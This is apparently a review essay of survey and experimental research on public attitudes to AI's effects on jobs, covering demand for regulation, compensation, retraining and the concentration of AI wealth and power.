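Substituters were more likely to be women, middle-aged, white and rural, while Complementers were more often men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban. Substituters came from both the political left and right. Compared with Complementers, those in the United States were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and those in Canada were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions.

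The survey can't establish that beliefs about AI shaped the policy choices. People who already want less immigration, or distrust big companies, may also be more inclined to believe the worst about AI. The sample came from YouGov's opt-in panel and the researchers did not weight it, so the group sizes are only rough estimates for the population. Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI and jobs since 2023, which may have turned some Uncertains into Substituters.

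### Why new jobs matter

In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) report how demand for rules changes with AI's effect on employment. Their survey covered 24,493 people in 11 countries: the United States, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They date the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–25 in another, both before the public argument over AI safety in September 2026.

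A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Respondents also said how strictly they would regulate workplace AI under different scenarios. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising companies' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

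People wanted the strictest rules for layoffs that benefited nobody. This is surprising because, if they mainly resented companies for getting rich at workers' expense, they should have wanted the strictest rules for layoffs that raised profits. Many people may be willing to accept some job losses if the economy gains something in return.

New jobs reduced the demand for rules, even though those jobs might go to different people in different towns. This suggests that people worry about jobs across society, because a laid-off clerk gains little when a company hires an engineer elsewhere. It also suggests that many people who want strict rules are reacting to expected job losses rather than to AI itself, and would accept looser rules if they saw AI creating enough work.

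### Where fear does raise support for compensation

Other surveys give the insurance theory more support. *Preferred Policy Responses to Technological Change* (Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 24 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies. People who felt more at risk from technology supported compensation more and social investment, such as education and training, less. Graduates, high earners and people who constantly used technology at work leaned the other way. But when members of these better-off groups felt at risk, they too became more supportive of compensatory and protective policies. AI threatens many of their jobs, so worried accountants could come to want the same policies as worried machinists.

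Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025), in *Policy interventions for the future of work*, found that people who expected displacement supported nearly every policy they were asked about. The study analysed a May 2022 survey of 1,035 Australians. Between 74% and 83% supported each of three education and training policies, and 70% supported a basic income for workers facing possible job loss. Fewer than half wanted a limit on working hours (47%) or a tax on robots and technology companies (43%).

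The more strongly people expected technology to replace workers, the more they supported the basic income, the robot tax and the training. Each one-point rise in that expectation went with a rise of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points in support, both on five-point scales. Stronger expectations didn't go with clearly higher support for limiting working hours. This suggests the pattern isn't only due to some respondents agreeing with whatever a survey puts to them, since that habit should have raised support for shorter hours as well.

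*Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?* (Fan, Ning and He, 2024) reports a survey experiment in China about companies installing robots. Participants preferred training, which helps workers adapt, over a robot tax, a quota on robots or unemployment benefits. They also supported government action more when the robots were replacing people in dangerous workplaces, even though that is where robots do most good. Fan and colleagues explain that people want to help workers they regard as deserving, through policies that don't hold technology back.

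### Why the studies disagree

The survey results differ partly because the questions did. The Spanish survey paired compensation with a tax rise, while the Australian survey mentioned no cost and let people support every policy. The North American survey made people choose between policies. A worker with the same opinions could therefore seem to prefer protection in one study and support every policy in another.

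"Compensation" also covers very different policies. Churchill and colleagues review several studies in which fear of automation raised support for unemployment benefits or redistribution but not for a universal basic income, support for which depended more on ideology. The Australian question described a basic income for workers who might lose their jobs, which is close to unemployment benefit. The insurance theory would therefore predict support for it, although the result looks like an exception to the pattern in those studies.

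The surveys also differed in whose jobs they asked about. The Spanish question was about the respondent's own prospects, whereas the Australian one was about jobs in general, and two of the three education policies in the Australian survey were for young people. A 58-year-old who expects to lose her own job may have little use for a two-year course but still want her grandson to take one. This can't explain everything, however, because people in Germany who feared losing their own job to AI were more likely to want retraining (Weisstanner 2025, cited by Churchill and colleagues).

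*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, reviews earlier research and concludes that people at risk of losing their jobs may want to slow technology down, regulate it or even speed it up, depending on what they think they and society will gain. Fear often raises support for unemployment benefits, as the insurance theory predicts, but it also raises support for taxing, regulating or slowing technology, which the theory doesn't predict. Training is popular with most people whether or not they are afraid, so a government that offers only training may satisfy the public in general and still disappoint the most worried workers.

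### What economists and the public would choose

Economists and the public both like retraining, but they disagree about guaranteed work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 401 members of the US public, AI experts and skilled forecasters about six policies. The table shows the share who would introduce each of five of these policies with at most minor changes.

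| Policy | How it would work | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years, paid for by a small payroll tax | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months, paid for by higher payroll taxes on employers | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for by a 15% value-added tax | 37.4% | 47.9% |
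| Compute tax | A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the proceeds going to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | A public job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one, paid for by a 0.5% value-added tax | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists rejected the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any other policy on the list. They expected a basic income to lower that share by two percentage points, and its opponents worried that people would work less and that a 15% tax would hold back the economy. The public's preference for guaranteed work over a guaranteed income suggests that many people want a job for more than the money.

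These descriptions included the cost, which makes the answers more informative than most polls on AI. But the compute tax was the only protective policy in the survey. Respondents couldn't choose to limit layoffs or slow the adoption of AI at work, so the survey doesn't show how much economists and the public disagree on the question that divided worried workers from others in Spain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, dates the survey to between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. In that scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and the economists expected this to result in about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. Some doubted that retraining could keep up. The economists gave their views on the policies without assuming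 a particular scenario, so one who came to expect rapid progress might answer differently.

Retraining also has a mixed record. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines the main federal programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and concludes that the public system may be poorly suited to technological change. Very few people in its data received formal retraining, so the findings are stronger evidence against the current system than against retraining in general. Apprenticeships and partnerships with private employers had the best results. Karger and colleagues cite more encouraging research on a US programme for workers displaced by trade, which shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year on average and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000.

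### The economic case against protecting jobs

If AI lets a company produce as much with fewer people, the workers it no longer needs can do other work, and the country can produce more in total. In principle, the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. A rule that preserves the old jobs gives up this gain, and customers may pay for it through higher prices without noticing. Gallego and colleagues accept that slowing technology could reduce growth more than redistribution would, even though politicians may find it easier to win support for the slowdown.

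Some economists accept that the speed of automation matters. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek and Juelfs (2022) in which a planner maximising total welfare would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce relatively little and don't much value their jobs for reasons other than pay. Karger and colleagues take the model to support a managed transition rather than resistance, but it is also consistent with slowing automation if workers could not otherwise keep up.

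The people who gain from a new technology could compensate those who lose from it, but markets don't require them to, and workers may reasonably doubt that governments will require it. A promise of future benefits is also easier to break than a rule that protects workers' jobs. To avoid a protectionist backlash, Borwein and colleagues therefore urge governments to invest in skills before opposition to AI hardens.

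### The case for slowing automation

Companies may also automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that companies ignore part of the damage when they replace workers, because those workers also buy from other companies. Suppose ten companies share the same customers equally. One saves $20,000 a year by replacing a worker, who can't find another job and spends $40,000 less. The company loses only a tenth of that spending, or $4,000 in sales, so the layoff is profitable. But if all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses $40,000 in sales. Lost sales reduce profit by less than their full value, but all ten companies could still end up worse off.

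In *The AI Layoff Trap*, whether companies automate too much or too little depends on how much of their lost earnings displaced workers recover in new jobs. If workers recover less than they lost, they have less to spend and companies automate too much. Companies automate too little if workers end up earning more than before, because each company gets only a small part of the extra spending. The paper puts most economies in the first situation, since displaced workers have typically had large, lasting losses of earnings.

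This argument assumes that nothing replaces the lost spending. But owners may spend or invest some of what they save on wages, and building data centres and power plants creates skilled jobs. Even if the argument is right, it supports retraining, wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job) and help for new companies as well as taxes or limits on automation, because all three would raise η and so reduce the excess automation itself.

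The tax system may add to job losses. Karger and colleagues cite an argument by Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) that governments tax wages but let companies deduct the cost of machines, which rewards automation even when a person could do the work as cheaply. A tax on automation might correct this existing bias. Such a tax would still be hard to design, because an official would have to decide whether software had replaced a bookkeeper or helped her.

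### Steering AI towards workers

Governments could also try to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides policies for AI and work into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". The "steers" do not fit neatly into the protective, compensatory or adaptive categories, because they aim to change the technology rather than slow it down, pay the people it displaces or retrain them.

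Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, make the best-known case for steering. They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They argue that companies invest too little in it because developers and employers have the wrong incentives, past investment in automation encourages more of it, and many people in the industry assume that automation is the goal. Their nine policy directions include tax reform, antitrust enforcement, investment in health care and education, and intellectual property rights over workers' expertise.

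Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change: making labour more productive, making capital more productive, automating tasks, levelling out differences in expertise and creating new tasks. They regard only new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, because these create demand for expertise that didn't exist before. Levelling expertise is more ambiguous, because a program that lets a trainee draft a contract as well as an experienced lawyer helps the trainee but makes the lawyer's experience less valuable.

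Steering AI toward helping workers would suit much of the public if it worked. Complementers already expect AI to make workers better at their jobs, and in the 11-country survey people wanted much looser rules when AI created new work. But governments would have to know in advance which systems would have these effects. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, shares the aim of more equal gains from technology but objects that the proposal never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. For example, the same AI customer service assistant could help ten employees answer harder questions or let their employer keep only five of them.

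Which of these happens depends partly on the employer and on whether the staff can object. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* says technology has had little to do with slow wage growth for most workers, and blames policies that left them with too little power to bargain with employers. If that is right, stronger unions would protect the ten employees better than any attempt to choose their software.

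## Whether fear of job loss causes support for regulation

Gallego and colleagues found that workers in Spain who worried about technology were more likely to want it slowed down, but the worry may not have been the reason. A man who distrusts anything Silicon Valley makes might tell a pollster that AI will probably take his job and that the government should regulate AI. If his union then won him a guaranteed job for life, he would stop expecting to lose his job but would still support regulation. A survey full of people like him would show a strong correlation between job fear and support for regulation, even though the fear caused none of the support.

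Support for regulation could also cause fear of job loss. Someone who already wants AI regulated, perhaps because of faked videos, may pay more attention to bad news about AI, including news of layoffs. Researchers can compare people with the same income, education and politics, but they can adjust only for what they have measured.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the messages people see. The groups begin with about the same number of distrustful people, so any later difference between them should come from the message. But to test whether job fear causes support for regulation, the message has to raise that fear without changing anything else that affects support, and few experiments manage both.

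### How much job worry could explain

Poll figures can put a rough limit on the size of the effect. In May 2026 The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 US adult citizens how worried they were about AI replacing jobs that they and their families relied on, and how they saw AI's long-term impact on society. On the second question, 51% were pessimistic. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) shows how pessimism varied with worry. The second-to-last column multiplies each group's size by the percentage of that group who were pessimistic. The last column instead multiplies it by the percentage who were pessimistic among people who weren't worried at all.

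| Worry about family's jobs | Share of adults | Pessimistic about AI | Points added to the total | Points if as pessimistic as the unworried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 25% | 74% | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 100% | 51% | 51.4 | 35 |

If job worry vanished and everyone became as pessimistic as the unworried, total pessimism would fall from 51% to 35%. Worry could therefore explain about 16 of the 51 points:

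$$\frac{P(\text{pessimistic})-P(\text{pessimistic}\mid\text{not worried})}{P(\text{pessimistic})}=\frac{51-35}{51}\approx 0.31$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many lung cancer cases would disappear if nobody smoked. The result is an upper limit because the formula counts the whole difference between worried and unworried people as an effect of worry, though distrust of technology probably accounts for some of it.

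The limit is approximate because only about 370 people weren't worried at all, so their 35% could be off by around seven points in either direction. The link between worry and pessimism may also be stronger among people of the same age than in the whole sample, because adults under 30 worried more about their families' jobs than older people did but were also the most optimistic age group about AI.

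The calculation also covers only worry about jobs that respondents' own families depend on. A retired teacher may have no such worry and still be pessimistic because she expects millions of other people to lose their jobs. Her pessimism counts towards the 35%, so the 16 points are an upper limit on the effect of people's concern for themselves and their families, but not on the effect of their concern for society.

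Pessimism about AI isn't the same as wanting it regulated, either. In Annenberg's poll, support for more government action was 40 points higher among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country than among those who expected a very positive one. If personal job worry had moved 16% of adults from the very positive group to the very negative one, it would account for about six of the 65 points of support for regulation. This crude estimate combines two different polls and leaves out anyone who likes AI in general but wants a rule to protect their own job. Even so, personal worry is unlikely to explain most of the support.

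### Forecasts and news reports

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested whether people want more protection when they think job losses are close. The study surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast. Participants then rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on a basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

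Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more concerned or more supportive of any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, those groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than the claim that AI would take over whole professions within two years.

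This experiment is the most direct evidence against a causal link, because concern went up and support for the policies did not. But the rise in concern was modest, and any resulting rise in support would be smaller still. If the forecasts made 5% of readers newly worried and half of those came to favour limits on automation, support would rise by 2.5 points. If the four groups were about the same size, the study would probably have missed any change below four or five points on a yes-or-no question. So the experiment rules out a large effect from reading a short forecast, but it can't show how serious fear would affect support.

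Zhang found much the same in earlier studies, described in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). She gave people information about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job, which changed their beliefs about the risk but not which policies they wanted. The paper also notes that experiments have generally found weaker links between technological risk and social policy preferences than ordinary surveys have. One would expect this difference if part of the correlation in the surveys came from something other than fear.

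Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine, repetitive work or white-collar, cognitive work, and compared them with a placebo group. They expected the news to raise support for regulating AI, especially among people who read about their own type of job. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, as the researchers had predicted.

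People may need to understand what AI can do before a news story about office work makes them think of their own jobs. If so, the effect could grow as more people learn about the technology. But Heinrich and Witko could not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about technology differ from others in many ways. They may simply follow the news more closely and have firmer ideas about what regulation would involve.

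### Watching AI do the work

In *What if you see it?*, Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers what AI could do in their own jobs, which a general forecast leaves them to guess. The experiment covered about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations that generative AI directly affects. The treatment group watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. On average, the video made them more optimistic about the technology's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened.

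The researchers used principal stratification, a method that groups people by how the treatment would change them. Some workers would feel more threatened after the video than without it, and others would feel more optimistic. Simply comparing viewers who felt threatened with viewers who felt optimistic would have brought back the original problem, because many of the threatened viewers would have felt that way without the video and might have been distrustful to begin with. Nobody can observe the same worker both with and without the video, so the researchers had to estimate who belonged in which group, using assumptions they couldn't fully check. They then estimated how the video changed policy views within each group.

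*What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) reports that workers who felt more threatened after watching the video became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes, trade protection and codetermination (a system that gives employees a say in how their company is run). Those who became more optimistic became less supportive of these policies. Support for traditional welfare programmes changed less. However, an earlier summary from December 2025 listed redistribution among the policies that the more threatened workers came to favour, so the result for welfare is less settled than the result for AI regulation, which appears in both versions.

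This experiment is the best evidence that feeling threatened at work can itself raise support for regulating AI. It also shows how an average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 40 become more optimistic and their support for an automation tax falls by ten points, 30 become more threatened and their support rises by ten points, and the rest don't change. Average support falls by only one point, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the video had almost no effect. Some of the small average effects in other experiments may have the same explanation.

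Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

The ChatGPT users were no more likely than the others to expect to lose their job, either to technology or to someone more skilled with it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see benefits in AI, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they became more supportive of government-funded training.

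In this experiment, support for limits on AI fell while job fear stayed the same, so it can't show how job fear affects support. Whether people find AI useful or dangerous evidently affects their support independently of job fear, and researchers would miss that effect if they surveyed people only about jobs.

Gallup found that frequent AI users are more likely to fear for their jobs. Using ChatGPT didn't raise that fear in this study, which fits the explanation that frequent users tend to have more exposed jobs. But the typical participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes, which is too short to reproduce the effect of watching software improve at one's own work for months. Everyone in the sample also already had a ChatGPT account, at a time when most people did not, and very few thought they were likely to lose their job.

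### A politician's speech

Most people will hear about AI and jobs from politicians and the media rather than from an occupation-specific video. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They wrote three speeches by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. The balanced speech included both sets of predictions and both promises. Each participant read one speech or none.

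Among people who read no speech, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how many percentage points each speech added or took away.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

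The pessimistic speech clearly raised demand for government action, but fear may not be the only cause. The speech also promised to protect workers, and some readers may have responded to that promise. Battiston and colleagues did not test a version that described only the threat. However, readers were not simply agreeing with any politician who proposed action, because the optimistic speech also promised government action, to support AI, and demand for intervention fell.

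The pattern is less clear for particular policies. Participants could choose as many as they liked from a list of nine. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for stricter rules on technology companies, for redistribution and for education. The clearest difference was in support for a tax on robots, which was higher among readers of the pessimistic speech than among readers of the optimistic one.

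The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 points in the United States, but by only 2.7 points in Germany, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, so people had heard a lot of other political news.

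To measure whether people would act on their views, Battiston and colleagues also put three petitions on Change.org, matching the three speeches, and asked participants whether they would sign one. In the control group, 45% said they would. The pessimistic speech changed people's opinions but made no clear difference to their willingness to sign, while the other two speeches made people less willing to sign any petition. The researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, though the result for the pessimistic speech does not clearly show this.

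People over 65 may be an exception, since the pessimistic speech made them 7.7 points more willing to sign the pessimistic petition. But the researchers examined many subgroups, and one or two such results could turn up by chance. Willingness to sign also didn't reliably lead to signing. Only around 3% of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the speech each person had read.

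### Occupation and perceived risk in seven countries

If people want AI regulated because it threatens their own jobs, support should differ between occupations. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such differences in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. Occupation did not predict their answers. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it.

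Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms didn't predict support either. This counts somewhat against the idea that dislike of big companies produces both job fear and the demand for rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg estimated all these relationships together, which can hide indirect effects. If distrust of Google makes people see more risk in AI, and that risk makes them want regulation, distrust will explain little more in a model that already includes perceived risk. Occupation could also have an indirect effect that is hidden in this way.

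Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that occupation makes no difference because people in all kinds of work worry about displacement. That is possible, but the result would look the same if job concerns had little to do with support for regulation. The survey also measured perceived risk from AI in general rather than fear of job loss.

Differences by age and income also suggest that something other than job worry accounts for much of the support for regulation. In YouGov's May poll of US adults, those under 30 were more worried than older people about AI replacing jobs their families relied on, and people with family incomes under $50,000 were more worried than those with higher incomes. In the seven countries, support for regulation rose with both age and income, so it tended to be lower in the kinds of groups that worried most about jobs in the YouGov poll. The comparison is loose, however,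 and in Quinnipiac's US poll Gen Z adults were slightly more likely than baby boomers to want the government to do more.

The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, and this preference was about as strong for AI at work as for AI in policing and war.

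People also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies for policing and war, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. If fear of layoffs were the main reason people wanted AI regulated, one would expect them to be especially keen on government rules for the workplace.

### Self-interest or concern for others

The obvious explanation for a link between fear of job loss and support for regulation is that people want AI restricted because it threatens their own income. If this were the only explanation, a message that did not change people's fear for their own jobs would not change their views on policy.

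Battiston and colleagues asked participants to estimate their chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years. The speeches did not significantly change these estimates. The pessimistic speech nevertheless raised demand for intervention, and many more of its readers cited job losses as an argument. The researchers therefore conclude that these readers were thinking about jobs in society as a whole rather than their own.

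The ChatGPT experiment partly fits this reading. The people who used ChatGPT expected to benefit from AI, and Haslberger and colleagues think their greater support for training came from concern about workers who wouldn't. This is an inference, since nobody asked them whom the training was for. Training is also an adaptive policy, and the same people became less supportive of limiting AI.

The video experiment is the main evidence for self-interest. It showed workers AI doing a task from their own job, and those who felt more threatened wanted more regulation. Anelli's *What if you see it?* suggests that educated workers would react this way because they have put years into specialised skills and have a strong incentive to protect them. But a translator who watches ChatGPT translate a contract also learns what it could do to other people's jobs. To separate fear for one's own job from concern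 about other people's, researchers could show half of the translators a video about translation and the other half a video about bookkeeping. Heinrich and Witko used a similar design and found the pattern expected from self-interest, but only among people who knew a lot about technology.

Personal and societal concern probably both contribute to support for regulation. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, which uses older Pew data, finds that societal concern is more than twice as common among workers as personal concern. Even if personal concern had twice as strong an effect on the support of each person who felt it, societal concern would still add slightly more to total support.

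Whether people fear for their own jobs or for other people's can affect whether they act on their opinions. Someone who expects to lose her own salary has more reason to join a union or change her vote than someone who feels sorry for call centre workers. This may be why the pessimistic speech changed opinions but not willingness to sign a petition, although Battiston and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

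Self-interest could also become more important. Most of these experiments took place in 2023 and 2024, when few workers had seen AI replace anyone. As companies use AI more widely, people may see more risk to their own jobs, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), which describes the ChatGPT study. Haslberger and colleagues plan to study whether self-interest then matters more.

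### Whether support had room to rise

Experiments may also find small effects because most people already want AI regulated, which leaves few for a frightening message to persuade. This ceiling effect can't have been very strong in the speech experiment, because the pessimistic speech persuaded nearly a fifth of the 36% who would otherwise have opposed intervention. It also doesn't explain why Menon and Zhang found no change in support for a basic income, which only about half of the public supported in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

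More plausibly, many people were already so worried about job loss that another warning could not worry them much more. Two-thirds of the control group in the speech experiment already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic speech increased mentions of job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, as one would expect if the pessimists had little room to become more worried. A typical experiment therefore measures the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard many, and its small effect doesn't show how much existing support for regulation depends on those earlier warnings.

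Trying to lower support may be more informative than trying to raise it. In six countries in 2024, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, the arguments about costs reduced support more than any other argument changed it. This is consistent with a ceiling effect, because support had more room to fall than to rise. But the arguments about costs may also have been newer to people than warnings about AI.

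To find out how much support depends on fear of job loss, researchers would have to remove that fear. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs but removed little fear, since the share of people who mentioned job losses fell by only 2.9 points. Demand for intervention fell by only 2.6 points, entirely among people who had been pessimistic before. New jobs had a much clearer effect in the survey by Sacchi and Buzzelli, but they asked respondents to assume that the jobs would exist, whereas readers of the speech had only a politician's prediction.

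## Concentrated wealth and power as a reason to regulate

Some people would want AI regulated even if it created as many jobs as it eliminated. A programmer who kept her job could still object that nearly all the extra income went to the shareholders of a few companies. Polls often mix this complaint about money with two worries about power. One is that a few companies will become too large and too hard to replace for governments to control. The other is that citizens will lose political influence once governments and employers no longer need their work.

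Concentrated wealth and concentrated power call for different rules. A tax on AI profits could spread the money without restricting AI, while controlling the companies would take competition law, audits or limits on what they may own. If citizens lose their influence, even a generous basic income may not protect them, because a government that doesn't need them could later cut the payments.

### Who people expect to gain

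The most detailed survey on this subject is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The polling firm Opinium questioned four separate samples for it between 16 and 29 April 2026. One sample was of employers, who were senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten staff.

| Group | People surveyed | Gains go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies | Gains shared fairly across society | AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest |
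|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK public, 16 and over | 2,000 | 65% | 7% | 22% |
| People aged 16–29 | 1,002 | 55% | 11% | 28% |
| University students | 1,000 | 57% | 18% | 34% |
| Employers | 506 | 58% | 18% | 10% |

Among those who gave an opinion, about 83% of the public and 62% of employers expected investors and large companies to take most of the gains from AI. The gap looks smaller when all respondents are counted, because 22% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 7% of employers.

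"Don't know" answers have the opposite effect on the figures for unrest, where they exaggerate the gap between students and the public. 31% of the public had no opinion, compared with 10% of students. Among those with an opinion, 32% of the public and 38% of students expected unrest, but still only 11% of employers did. The question also linked unrest to the speed of job losses, so it doesn't measure anger about inequality.

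Worry about who gets AI's gains is at least partly separate from worry about jobs. In the same survey, 49% of employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, so some of them must have held that view and still expected the owners to take most of the gains. In the United States, YouGov found in May 2026 that young adults were more likely than older people to believe AI's gains would benefit everyone, although they worried more about the jobs they depended on. If both worries came from a general dislike of AI, they would probably rise and fall together.

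Americans are about as doubtful as the British that they will share in the gains. In that May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 8% thought it very likely, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In June, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US workers from a probability panel, and only 6% expected workers to benefit most, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). The Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group that would welcome such a result, paid for the survey, but a British poll it had no part in also found that 6% of the public expected workers to gain most.

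Four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*.

People can expect to miss out on the gains from AI and still believe it will make the country richer. The share of Americans who expected it to help economic growth rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% in summer 2026, according to Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies treat workers and the public. In the same research, 72% of corporate leaders wanted to put the gains into research and development, and 54% wanted to put them into returns to shareholders. Most Americans think they should share in the gains, according to Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*.

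Some proposals to share AI companies' wealth have wide support. In June 2026 the research firm Verasight found that nearly seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, as a backer (InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026)). Many respondents had probably never considered the idea, and some might change their minds on learning that their own pension funds held the shares. AI companies have suggested milder versions themselves. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes policy memos from OpenAI and Anthropic that propose public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a new tax system.

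### Whether governments can control the companies

There is less polling evidence on corporate power than on money. In a King's College London survey, 52% of the UK public and 60% of UK employers agreed that AI would lead to "less transparency and accountability in corporate decision-making". When Ipsos put the statement to 1,085 Americans in January 2026, 36% agreed and 50% disagreed.

That gap is hard to explain, because the two countries gave similar answers on whether AI would increase inequality (51% agreed in the UK and 55% in the United States). Some people may have misread the statement, since agreeing with it meant saying there would be less of something. The statement also covers any company that uses AI, such as a bank that uses it to reject loan applications, so it doesn't show how many people think OpenAI or Google has become too powerful for governments to restrain.

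*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a May 2026 preprint, argues that training and running AI has concentrated capital and greatly increased investment in fixed assets. This gives technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. A company that has spent $50 billion on data centres in a country can't take them elsewhere if it dislikes the laws, so it has much more reason to influence laws on electricity, liability and training data than a company that rents its computers and can leave.

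The preprint also suggests that public opinion is unsettled because forecasts of which occupations AI threatens differ widely. It describes a majority as optimistic about AI's overall impact, but in the May YouGov poll pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one. It attributes such differences to age group and to how a survey frames the question.

*AI monopolies*, a paper in *Economic Policy*, warns that one or two providers of generative AI could gain control of a significant part of the economy and steer regulation to their own benefit. They might weaken rules or shape new ones, so the number of AI laws a country passes is a poor measure of its control over the companies.

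### Why governments share power

The worry about political influence starts from a theory of why democracy exists. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered higher wages or poor relief instead, but they could have withdrawn either once the threat had passed. Giving poorer men the vote made such concessions harder to reverse. More generally, elites share power when they would lose more from unrest or withheld labour than from the concession.

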